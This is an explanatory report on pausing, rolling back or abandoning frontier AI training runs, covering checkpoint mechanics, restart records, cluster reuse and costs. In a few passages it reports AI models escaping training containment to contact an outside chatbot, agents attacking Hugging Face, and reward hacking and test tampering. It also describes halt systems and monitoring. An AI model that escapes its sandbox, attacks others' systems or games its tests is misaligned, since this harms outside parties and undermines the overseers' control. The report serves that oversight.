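# Halting a frontier AI training run partway through: feasibility and cost

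## What a training run is and what halting it can mean

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models using a program that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until it does well at the tasks its makers set. One continuous training job is called a training run. It occupies a large computing cluster for weeks or months, and the model's abilities grow during the run, sometimes in jumps. A company could therefore learn halfway through that its model has become much better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems, and would have to decide what to do with the rest of the run.

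OpenAI stopped some of its training more than once in 2026. "Stopping" can mean several different things, and how much each achieves depends on the stage the training has reached.

### How a company makes a frontier model

What a model can do depends on the values of its internal numbers, called weights. A frontier model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. They start out random, and training is a search for better values.

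Pretraining is the first stage and usually the longest. Engineers cut a vast body of text and other data into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. A single step goes like this. The cluster feeds the model a batch of millions of tokens. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the program scores it by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one quarter means a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of one half a loss of about 0.69, so better predictions bring the loss down. The program then works out how the average loss would respond to a small change in each weight. That set of responses is the gradient, and the program uses it to nudge every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

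new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the model's weights. Real runs use more elaborate versions of this update rule with the same basic form, and a long run repeats the update hundreds of thousands of times or more.

All this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, called compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the gradient. By that rule, pretraining a model with 500 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens (round numbers, for illustration only) would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 specialised chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in about five weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that pretraining is especially sensitive to policies that affect access to computing resources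 because it needs so much compute.

A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers usually train it further on worked examples and then move to reinforcement learning (RL), where the model learns by trial and error to maximize a reward (Fortune, 2026). A typical task might be to fix a software bug. The model reads the files, edits the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps through hundreds of actions. A grading program then runs tests and awards 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. The model makes many attempts at the same task, and the update raises the probability of the choices that led to above-average scores and lowers that of the others. Since the reward reflects only what the grader checks, the model can also learn to score well in ways its trainers never intended, such as cheating on the tests, which is known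 as reward hacking.

In practice, the stages often overlap and repeat, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and different developers sometimes carry out different stages. One model may therefore come from several runs, such as a long pretraining run followed by a series of RL runs, each starting from the weights the previous run produced. This affects the cost of a halt, because a developer who abandons an RL run still has the pretrained weights.

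The developer's own staff and systems usually start using the finished model before anyone else does, a stage called internal deployment. The company then releases the model, either as a service it runs on its own machines or as open weights that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before they move from one stage to the next. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, but employees can use them with access to the internet and to company systems.

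### Pause, rollback and abandonment

A halt is any decision to stop a run before its planned end. Halts differ mainly in what happens to the work already done, which depends on checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything engineers need to continue the run from a given step.

In a pause, the developer stops the run and intends to resume it from the latest checkpoint. Almost no training is lost, and the main loss is time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL training on the company's latest models intended for deployment, during which OpenAI hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. In the same announcement, OpenAI said its largest planned RL run was on hold. Holding back a run that has not begun is a postponement, which is much easier because there is no run to interrupt.

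A rollback means returning to an earlier checkpoint and discarding the training done since. Suppose that on day 60 of a run, engineers find that the model has learned to tamper with its own tests, and they trace the habit to a set of tasks they added on day 50. They could restore the checkpoint from day 49, remove those tasks and resume training. They would lose eleven days of training but might get rid of the habit.

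Abandonment ends the run for good, even if the developer starts another. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filters around its training environment and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not resume training that model and planned a fresh run with more work on alignment, which means making the model behave as its makers intend.

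A developer that sees something alarming will probably pause the run first. Pausing keeps the other options open, so the developer can find out what happened before deciding whether to resume, roll back or abandon the run.

### Stopping learning and stopping action

A developer can stop updating the model's weights, so that it learns nothing more, or stop running the model altogether, so that it can no longer do anything. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "shutting it down". The table shows how they differ.

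| Activity | Do the weights change? | Can the model act? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Yes | No |
| RL training | Yes | Yes, with whatever tools the tasks provide |
| Testing a checkpoint | No | Yes, if the test includes tools |
| Internal deployment | No | Yes |
| Use after release | No | Yes |

In pretraining the difference hardly matters, because nothing the model predicts reaches a network or a person. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the real text and then discards them. The one exception is testing, when engineers may set tasks for a copy of the partly trained model. That copy can have tools even though the run itself provides none.

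RL is different because the model runs real commands on real computers, and if the isolation around those computers has a flaw, the commands can reach other systems. OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and internal deployments because it considered them its highest-risk workloads, since they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

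In the RL stage, the updates depend on the model's own attempts at tasks, so if engineers stop the model from running, learning soon stops too. But they can freeze the weights while attempts already under way continue, along with any tests and any copy that staff are using.

After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI immediately paused inference, which means running a model to get output from it, for research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another pause, after a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited use by staff. OpenAI paused access to the model but kept working on it, improving its alignment and monitoring before restoring some of that access.

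Stopping a model's actions also needs to be faster than stopping its updates, because an extra hour of updates will usually change the model very little, while an hour of action may be long enough for a whole intrusion. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for stopping actions quickly. The system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it covers the attempts a model makes for training as well as those it makes in tests. If the system itself goes down, model output stops too. Halting output doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps whatever abilities it had.

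### The case for relying on a halt

Sudden gains are a worry because safeguards that were adequate for last month's model may not be adequate for this month's. One response is that a gain during training is manageable because the developer can stop training before the model gets any further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) seems to rest on a similar view. It argues for requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run, which makes sense only if the developer can decline to continue.

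Spelled out, the reassuring answer has five premises:

1. Engineers can stop a run and resume it without ruining it.
2. The developer can bear the cost.
3. Someone notices the gain while the run is still going.
4. The people in charge order the halt.
5. The halt removes the danger, and does so more surely than recalling the model after release would.

The answer depends on all five premises. Someone who gave each premise a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would be only 59% confident that all five are true. However, some premises, if false, would undermine less of the answer than others.

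If a developer could not resume a training run after interrupting it, every halt would mean abandoning the run. The developer would probably continue after most first warnings, because they are rarely conclusive.

The cost of a halt determines how much evidence of danger a developer needs before stopping is worthwhile. Suppose the halt costs C, the chance that the gain is dangerous is p, and halting would prevent damage D if it is. Stopping is then worthwhile when p × D is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/D. With invented figures, a halt that costs $100 million and might prevent $10 billion of damage is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1%. If the halt costs $5 billion, the chance must be above 50%. So if the second premise fails, engineers can still stop the run, but only strong evidence of danger would justify it, and that evidence may come late.

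The third premise provides the trigger for a halt. If nobody notices the gain until the run is over, the ability to stop training doesn't help, and the developer must instead decide whether to use or release the finished model. Noticing late but still during the run is a milder failure, and how much milder depends on the stage. A week's delay in pretraining gives the model another week of learning, and in the RL stage the model also spends that week acting with its new ability.

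The ability to halt a run doesn't help if the people in charge refuse to use it. The same arithmetic suggests one way this could happen. Much of the damage D would fall on outsiders, and a company that counts only a tenth of it would need the probability to be ten times as high before a halt looked worthwhile, 10% instead of 1% in the cheaper example. Reassurance would then have to come from someone else with the power to stop the run, such as a government. Whether anyone has that power depends on law and enforcement, and showing that engineers can stop a run is very little evidence that someone does.

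The last premise is that a halt removes the danger, and does so better than a recall, which is the withdrawal of a model after people outside the company have begun to use it. A halt might not remove the danger, because the weights with the new ability are still in storage, where a thief could take them or a later management could use them again. A halt also doesn't undo anything the model has already done, and a new run on the same recipe may well produce the same ability again. In that case the halt has only delayed the danger, which is still worthwhile. The comparison with recall matters because, if recall worked just as well, a gain in ability discovered after release would be no worse than one found in training, and there would be no special reason to catch it before the run ended.

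## How a run is saved, stopped and restarted

The first premise is that engineers can stop and resume a run without ruining it. They have had a lot of practice, because hardware failures in a large cluster force a long run to stop and restart many times.

### What a checkpoint holds

The weights are enough to use a model, but training needs more than the weights to carry on as before. Most large runs use a version of the update rule called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. The update is

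new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the changes smaller for weights whose gradients have been large. The averages take many steps to build up, and a run that restarts without them makes badly sized changes for a while. *LLMTailor* (2026), which presents a tool for saving checkpoints, warns that leaving them out can cause large spikes in the loss.

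A full checkpoint therefore contains:

- the weights
- the optimizer state, which is mainly the two averages
- the run's position in the training data, so that it neither repeats nor skips a batch
- its position in the learning-rate schedule, the plan for how the learning rate changes over the run
- the state of the random-number generators, so that any random choices continue in the same sequence.

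Almost all the space goes to the first two. To save time, the chips do most of their arithmetic with 16-bit copies of the weights, but the program applies its updates to 32-bit copies, because many updates are so small that 16-bit rounding would wipe them out. *TierCheck* (2026) puts the total at 14 bytes per weight, which for a model with one trillion weights breaks down like this:

| Item | Bytes per weight | Size for one trillion weights |
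| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| 32-bit weights | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Average gradient | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Average squared gradient | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Everything else | Almost none | Negligible |
| Total | 14 | 14 terabytes |

Some developers leave the 16-bit copy out of the checkpoint, since the program can recreate it from the 32-bit one. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes such a checkpoint, which takes 12 bytes per weight. For a model with 166.7 billion weights, it came to 1,863 gibibytes, or about 2 terabytes.

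A large cluster can easily write a 14-terabyte checkpoint, because a thousand machines sharing the job would write only 14 gigabytes each. Keeping every checkpoint is harder. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes training a model with 375 billion weights for 450,000 steps and saving about every 250 steps, which makes some 1,800 checkpoints of several terabytes each. The team deleted most of the older ones and usually kept one for every 5,000 steps. A developer who does the same can restart from only a few points in the previous week.

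### How often to save

If training stands still during each save, frequent saving wastes time. Rare saving also wastes time, because a failure destroys all the work since the last checkpoint. Let δ be the time that training stands still for one save, M the average time between failures and T the interval between saves. Saving takes up a fraction δ/T of the run. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 of work, which is a fraction T/(2M) of the run. The total loss is

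δ/T + T/(2M)

and it is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2 × δ × M)

John Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) derived the best interval between saves for mainframe computers as √(2 × save time × average time between failures). Young's machine took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 14.7 hours, so its best interval was 21 minutes. For a training run that takes one minute to save and fails every 168 minutes (2.8 hours), the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 168), or about 18 minutes, and a sudden stop destroys about 9 minutes of work on average.

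Even at this best interval, the run loses about 11% of its time to saving and repeated work. Engineers have reduced this loss by shortening the pause in training for each save. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the program copies the training state into the machines' ordinary memory, resumes training at once and writes the copy to storage in the background. Only the copying then counts as δ. If it takes one second, the best interval falls to about two and a half minutes and the loss to 1.4%. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, saved after every step. On 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the training arithmetic), each save held up training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds with a standard method.

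Other developers save less often. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives an equivalent of Young's formula and gives an interval of 48 minutes between saves for Ling-1T, a model with one trillion weights.

The formula assumes that failures come at random, but Young noted that they tend to cluster because people think they have fixed a fault when they haven't. The formula also ignores the difference between a breakdown and a decision to stop. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined 23 abnormal endings in a pretraining project on 504 GPUs, where the interval between checkpoints was 2.2 hours for much of the training. The average loss was 0.98 hours, close to half the interval, as the theory predicts. But some runs that failed unexpectedly lost two to three hours of training, while those that operators stopped shortly after a save lost only three to six minutes. A developer halting a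 run over a safety concern can also lose almost nothing by waiting for the next save, if the danger allows a short wait.

### How often runs already stop

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs in late 2021 and published a 114-page logbook written by the engineers on call. *OPT* (2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. In a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. *opt 175b*, a summary on Glenn Lockwood's website, estimates that the run made progress only 52% to 59% of the time.

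Engineers also stop runs because the training itself goes wrong. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss. Many spikes disappear within a few steps, but others can stop the model from learning properly. Google saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model it described in 2022. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it. The OPT engineers instead went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate.

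By the time Meta trained Llama 3, software handled most of the work of restarting a run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every 3.1 hours. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and engineers had to step in to a significant extent only three times.

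More recent runs at moderate scale have achieved an even higher share of useful time. Wan and colleagues report up to 97% over a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% to 97% for a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs.

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. A full restart takes up to 10 minutes even after a lot of work to speed it up, which can leave only 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. Restarts get slower as clusters grow because of network setup and the first training step, not checkpoint loading. The network connections between GPUs take about 200 seconds to set up at 98,000 GPUs, against 17 seconds at 16,000, and the first step after a restart can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. Saving more often doesn't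 shorten these delays. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) also warn in *SPARe* that restarts can take up most of the time at this scale.

Meta avoided restarting the whole cluster by dividing the GPUs into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training. The returning group copies the current state from a healthy one and rejoins. This raised useful time to 80%. A developer who wants to halt a run once, for safety, hardly needs this improvement, because it would face the ten-minute restart once rather than 80 times a day.

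Many stops are deliberate. Over three months, Wan and colleagues recorded 9,582 manual restarts at ByteDance, 17.3% of all incidents, mostly to install better code or test new settings. Restarts split one run on 1,000 GPUs into 28 stretches over ten days. Failures were so frequent that engineers often left less urgent changes until the next failure and installed them while the run was down. ByteDance's system could install new code and resume on 16,384 GPUs in 65 seconds when it reused the machines as they were, compared with 768 seconds when it released them and queued for them again.

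These records are good evidence for the first premise, at least for short stops. OPT, PaLM, Llama 3 and K2-Horizon all became working models after repeated interruptions. Developers are more likely to write papers about successful runs, so the records may omit some that did not recover. But it would be hard to explain how a run could survive several hundred interruptions if stopping and resuming did serious harm in itself.

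A resumed run can run into the same problem again. In one stretch of the 375-billion-weight run in *K2-Horizon*, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and software restarted the run from a checkpoint a few dozen steps earlier. The loss spiked again at nearly the same step in most of the attempts that got that far. It stopped spiking there only after the run went back 3,500 steps, and then new spikes appeared a little further on. Over the whole of pretraining, the team went back past the latest checkpoint 40 times. The furthest return discarded 4,217 steps, about 1% of the run.

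In the same episode, the automatic recovery software restarted the run from one checkpoint more than forty times before training got past the trouble. The team had chosen not to limit repeated restarts, because engineers can use a string of them to identify which checkpoint needs attention. Such software is designed to restart stopped runs, so anyone who orders a halt for safety must make sure that it doesn't treat the halt as another fault. The K2 Team's tools have separate commands for stopping a run cleanly and for recovering it.

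### What a long pause adds

Nearly all the stops above lasted minutes or hours. A pause of several weeks doesn't alter the checkpoint, but the plan, the software and the machines can change in that time.

The learning-rate schedule usually counts training steps, so a run that is paused for a month resumes with the learning rate it had when it stopped. The schedule becomes a problem if the developer decides after the pause to finish early. Meta planned for Llama 3's learning rate to fall along a cosine curve from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ over 1,200,000 steps. Halfway through such a schedule, the rate is still about 4 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times its final value. A model taken from that point has missed the small updates at the end and will probably be worse than one trained from the start on a schedule half as long.

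Developers of some newer runs don't fix the length in advance. The K2 Team held the learning rate constant throughout pretraining for all but its smallest model, then averaged the last few checkpoints and lowered the rate in a later stage. A developer using this method could stop at almost any step and still finish the model properly.

Software changes are routine even without a pause. The OPT engineers moved to a newer version of their training program partway through, and Wan and colleagues describe constant changes to the code during runs that last months. After changing the code, ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back several steps, repeat them and check whether the losses match the original ones bit for bit. A developer could run the same test after a long pause if the hardware and settings allowed exact repetition, which they often don't. Salpekar and colleagues had to turn off some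 speed improvements to get identical results from identical inputs. A resumed run may therefore differ slightly from an uninterrupted one, but this seldom matters for the quality of the model.

A run may also restart on different machines. Older checkpoints were often designed to resume on the same arrangement of GPUs, but the Olmo-core format doesn't depend on the arrangement. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a separate program that reshapes the optimizer state for a different number of machines. A new set of machines also needs testing. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that the cloud provider assigned a new, anonymous set of machines at every restart, so the team couldn't keep a list of unreliable ones and had to run checks each time.

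A paused run may have to wait for machines before it can restart. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a run on a new cluster that later opened to other users, after which every new training job had to queue until enough machines were free. A company that gives its cluster to other projects during a pause could face the same wait.

If the optimizer state were unusable, the developer could still continue from the weights. The K2 Team did this by choice when it changed its data partway through pretraining. It discarded the optimizer state and raised the learning rate from almost zero to its normal value over 1,000 steps, while the optimizer, Adam, built up new averages. The loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps, compared with 0.88 before the change, though the new data makes the two figures hard to compare. Training then continued for another 240,000 steps, so the warm-up was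 about 0.4% of that phase.

There is much less evidence about long pauses in the middle of a run than about brief restarts. However, developers regularly store a finished pretraining checkpoint while they prepare data for the next stage, then continue training from it. The problems above mainly add engineering work, and none of them makes a stored model unusable.

### Resuming an RL run

An RL run has more parts to restart than a pretraining run, in which all the GPUs do the same kind of work. RL involves two jobs, generating attempts at tasks and using the scored attempts to update the weights. Depending on the system, these jobs take turns on the same GPUs or run at the same time on separate ones, with the updated weights sent over the network to the machines that generate attempts.

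*Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary restarts work badly in RL post-training. One RL step can take minutes or hours, because each attempt at a task may involve writing long answers and waiting for tools. Generating these attempts takes about 80% of the time for reasoning tasks and half for tasks that involve tools. If one machine fails and the system restarts everything, it loses all the unfinished attempts, so a model 290 actions into a 300-action software repair has to begin again.

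After a restart, the machines that update the model and those that generate attempts can also have different weights. If the updating machines fail at step 120 and recover from a checkpoint saved at step 110, the generating machines still have the weights from step 120. Their attempts then come from a different version of the model, and the system has to redo the intervening steps. Chen and colleagues recommend saving after every step, which adds relatively little time because RL steps are so long. Each save blocks the updating machines for about five seconds, and if separate machines generate the attempts, they can continue during the save.

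Their system also restarts only the part that failed. In a test on 256 GPUs, the researchers caused a failure on the updating side in one of every ten steps. The cluster did useful work more than 80% of the time, compared with 60% for ByteDance's method of restarting everything. The model had only 8 billion weights, so the figures may not hold for a frontier run. *Belayer* (2026) describes a system that also recovers the text of an unfinished attempt, so the model can continue writing where it stopped after a failure.

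These improvements make it harder to halt a run for safety, because a system like the one Chen and colleagues built is designed to keep the generating machines working when the updating machines stop. The developer has to stop both groups of machines, and probably the tools as well, since a command the model has started may keep running after the model stops.

The simplest way to resume after a pause is to restore the weights on all the machines and restart the unfinished attempts from the beginning. This loses roughly one step's worth of attempts, perhaps a few hours of work. Completed attempts that are waiting for an update can still be useful after a month, because their usefulness depends on how many updates the model has had since it made them, and the model isn't updated during a pause.

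The tasks may not survive a pause as well. An attempt often depends on a temporary computer with half-edited files and running programs, which a normal checkpoint doesn't include. The developer can restart the task on a new one if it has kept the original files and software versions. Tasks that use a live website or an outside company's service are harder to restore, because the site may have changed during the pause and the grading program may then reject correct answers. This should be less of a problem for OpenAI's frontier runs, which have no live internet access.

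## What an idle cluster can do during a pause

A pause leaves thousands of GPUs without their main workload. The developer usually pays for them either way, so the cost of the pause depends a good deal on whether they can do other useful work.

### How jobs share a cluster

Most large clusters run many jobs at once. Researchers submit jobs to the scheduler, a program that sets which jobs start, when, and on which machines. A training job normally needs all its GPUs at the same time, because each step combines results from all of them. If a job needs 4,000 GPUs and only 3,000 are free, it must wait for the other 1,000 unless the scheduler takes them from less important jobs. A job that loses its machines goes back into the queue and can later continue from its last checkpoint.

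*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheduling rules on two clusters at Meta, one with 16,000 GPUs and the other with 8,000. Each group of users has a quota, and the scheduler ranks waiting jobs by several factors, including how long they have waited. A high-priority job can displace a lower-priority one only after the lower-priority job has run for two hours, so that even the least important jobs make some progress. More than 90% of jobs took up less than one eight-GPU machine, but together they used less than 10% of the GPU time. On the larger cluster, jobs with 256 GPUs or more used 66% of the GPU time.

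A frontier run can be far bigger than any other job in the queue. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (He, Jiang et al., 2025) describes a ByteDance pretraining run that used more than 9,600 GPUs, over half of its cluster, for over a month.

### When the largest job stops

Suppose engineers pause a run of that size just after a save. The training program has to exit before anyone else can use the machines. If the engineers leave it loaded so that they can resume quickly, the scheduler still counts the GPUs as occupied and starts no other jobs on them. The GPUs also keep drawing power. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) measures this power use in an academic cluster.

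Once the program exits, the scheduler starts the most important queued jobs that fit and puts smaller ones in the gaps. Filling 9,600 GPUs would take 1,200 jobs of one machine each, or about 38 jobs of 256 GPUs, so the cluster is much easier to fill when plenty of medium-sized jobs are queued.

Quotas can keep other projects from using idle GPUs. *DeepShare* (2026) examined a university cluster where fixed monthly quotas kept jobs waiting while GPUs stood idle. Average use of the GPUs' computing power was only 19.8% over a week. A developer that pauses its largest run may therefore need to raise other projects' quotas so that they can use the freed GPUs.

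Before the run resumes, the scheduler has to clear the machines again. A simulation of this by He and colleagues used records of real jobs. Four hours before a run needed more than 1,200 machines, the scheduler began to reserve them, and it put a new job on a reserved machine only if it predicted that the job would finish in time. The share of the cluster with work on it fell from 90% to below 50%. Even if all the reserved machines had stood empty for the full four hours, the idle time would have equaled only about 1% of a two-week pause.

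The loss could be much greater if nobody knows when the pause will end, because the developer may leave machines idle for days in case the run resumes. The developer can avoid most of this loss by running jobs that can give up their machines at short notice. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a system that lends idle GPUs to inference jobs and takes them back within seconds.

Pausing and resuming a run repeatedly is more disruptive than pausing it once. On one of Meta's clusters, a 1,024-GPU job failed and went back into the queue 35 times, displacing other jobs 548 times. A developer that kept lifting and reimposing a pause on a much larger run could displace its other research jobs in the same way.

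### How much other work there is

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference for its products. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's 2025 spending, which are based on press reports, work out at about 60% for R&D and 40% for serving customers.

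In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. If OpenAI's 2024 share still held in 2025, final runs took about 5% of all its compute that year, other R&D about 45% and serving customers about 50%.

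So a developer has plenty of other uses for its machines over a year, but a large run can take much more than its average share while it is under way. If a year's final runs take 10% of R&D compute and all fall within ten weeks, they take about half of the compute available in those weeks. Besides small experiments, the other 90% includes generating training data and training models that the company never releases, and some of those runs may be as hard to fit in as the one that stopped.

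A large experiment budget also doesn't prove that more experiments are waiting, since the budgeted ones already have machines. Meta's clusters are better evidence of a queue. They were 83% and 85% in use on average, and Kokolis and colleagues say that capacity limited output more than the supply of work did. However, jobs can use machines poorly even when the queue is long. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found a median wait of two days for jobs that needed several GPUs, on a cluster that was using only 29% of its GPU computing power.

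The smaller experiments already in the queue are the easiest work to start. They help the developer choose methods for its next model, but it has probably run the most promising ones already, so each additional experiment is likely to be slightly less useful.

Evaluations can run almost anywhere on the cluster, because engineers can split them into thousands of separate tasks, and each copy of the model needs only enough GPUs to hold it. They are also among the most useful jobs to run during a safety pause, when the developer wants to know what the latest checkpoint can do. But a test that gives the model tools lets it act, and the developer may have paused the run to prevent that.

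Safety research is another obvious use for the idle machines. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August 2026. How much compute this work can use depends on how many experiments the researchers have ready. A team that normally uses a small part of a cluster may not be able to plan enough good experiments in two weeks to fill half of it.

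Serving customers could use much more of the idle cluster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A developer short of serving capacity could earn money by running more copies of its released models on the freed machines.

### The reuse share

The reuse share is the fraction of the freed capacity that does work of comparable value. A simple way to estimate it is

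r = f × v

where f is the fraction of the freed GPU-hours that other jobs occupy, and v is the value of an hour of that work compared with an hour of the halted run, counting anything above 1 as 1. If other jobs fill 80% of the hours and their work is worth 60% as much, the reuse share is 48%.

The first number is easy to measure, but the second requires judgement. The developer gave the machines to the halted run, which suggests that it thought the other work was worth less. The other work may also use the chips less fully. On a cluster that served a single language-model project, *SAKURAONE* (2026) found that jobs on 17 to 32 machines, mainly continued pretraining, had a median GPU utilization of 98.4%. Denain and Wu note that experiments lose more time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. But an alarming discovery can make the halted run worth less than the developer had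 thought, and safety work worth more.

For a two-week pause of one run on a busy shared cluster, a reuse share of around half seems plausible, though this is a guess. It would be higher if the end date were known and customers were waiting for capacity. On a cluster that a developer set up for one run, the share would be close to zero until staff brought in other work. The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, for example, had 60 machines for training and three spares.

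### What limits reuse

Medium-sized jobs can use most of a freed cluster efficiently, because their speed depends little on which of its machines they run on. ByteDance's cluster connects its machines in groups, and He and colleagues found that when traffic had to cross between groups, direct transfers slowed by up to 70% and operations that combine data from many GPUs by up to 17%. But when they trained a scaled-down model on 96 GPUs across two groups, the best arrangement of machines was only about 2% faster on average than the others. Distance between sites is a bigger problem than the network within a cluster, because a job can't easily combine machines at two faraway sites, and moving it to another site means copying its data there first.

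Memory and chip type determine which models can run on the freed machines. A model with one trillion 16-bit weights needs 2 terabytes of memory to hold them, which means at least 11 GPUs with 192 gigabytes each, like those in *From Detection to Recovery*, or 25 of the 80-gigabyte GPUs in Meta's research clusters. *StickyInvoc* (2026) describes a cluster with 567 GPUs of 18 different types. The machines for a frontier run are usually much more uniform, but engineers may have to adapt a program before it runs well on a different company's chips.

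The security concerns that lead to a pause can also keep other jobs from using the idle machines. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for all work on Astra, an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities, and for other cyber-related work. Many of these jobs were already in the queue but stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety work.

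Staff time is scarce for a similar reason. Someone has to choose the data and settings for a large new job and test it at a smaller scale, and the people who know how may be busy investigating the problem. AI agents that write code can do some of this work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at standard prices, was doubling roughly every month. But if the halt also covers internal deployment of the strongest models, researchers lose some of that help when they need it to prepare new jobs.

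Contracts affect what the developer can do with machines it can't use itself. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) mentions Anthropic's reported contract with xAI, an AI company owned by SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month. If that price is fixed, Anthropic owes it whether or not it uses the machines. A tenant also may not be free to rent them to someone else. An owner has more freedom, and SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Still, customers who want thousands of GPUs for two weeks at a few days' notice are probably hard to find.

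Contracts can also make it harder to catch up after the pause. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers may not control the machines cloud companies use to serve the developers' models, so they may be unable to move that capacity to research.

Stopping a large run also causes a sudden drop in electricity demand. A modern training GPU can draw about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw about 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes swings of tens of megawatts when large numbers of GPUs start or stop work together. Operators can soften these swings by starting other jobs in stages or by running meaningless arithmetic on the idle chips for a while. This may delay reuse a little, but clusters already must handle similar swings whenever a large run fails and restarts.

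The developer may also have reserved the machines for its next run. If that run is ready early, it can use the freed capacity at once, which greatly raises the reuse share, but the paused run may then have to wait for machines before it can resume. If the next run is an RL run that starts from the paused model's weights, it can't begin until the paused run has finished.

### Halting one run and halting all of them

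All these limits are tighter when a company stops all its frontier training. OpenAI's August pause was only partial, since other research and work on customer products reportedly continued (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

A broad halt frees more machines than a narrow one, but it also rules out much of the work that could have used them. If a halt frees F% of the company's compute and permitted work could use W% of the company's compute, that work can fill at most W/F of the freed capacity. With invented figures, halting one run might free 20% of the company's compute when other projects are ready to use 15%, so those projects could fill up to three quarters of the freed capacity. Halting all frontier training might free 40% when permitted work could use only 10%, enough to fill a quarter. The reuse share would be lower still if that work were less valuable.

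Serving released models to customers could use some of the cluster's remaining capacity, because it doesn't involve training. A longer halt would also give staff time to prepare other work, but this helps only if the halt allows that work to run.

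## What a halt costs, and why money already spent does not count

The second premise is that the developer can afford to halt. A frontier run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a short pause wastes only a small part of that, and the money already spent is gone whether or not the developer halts.

### What a frontier run costs

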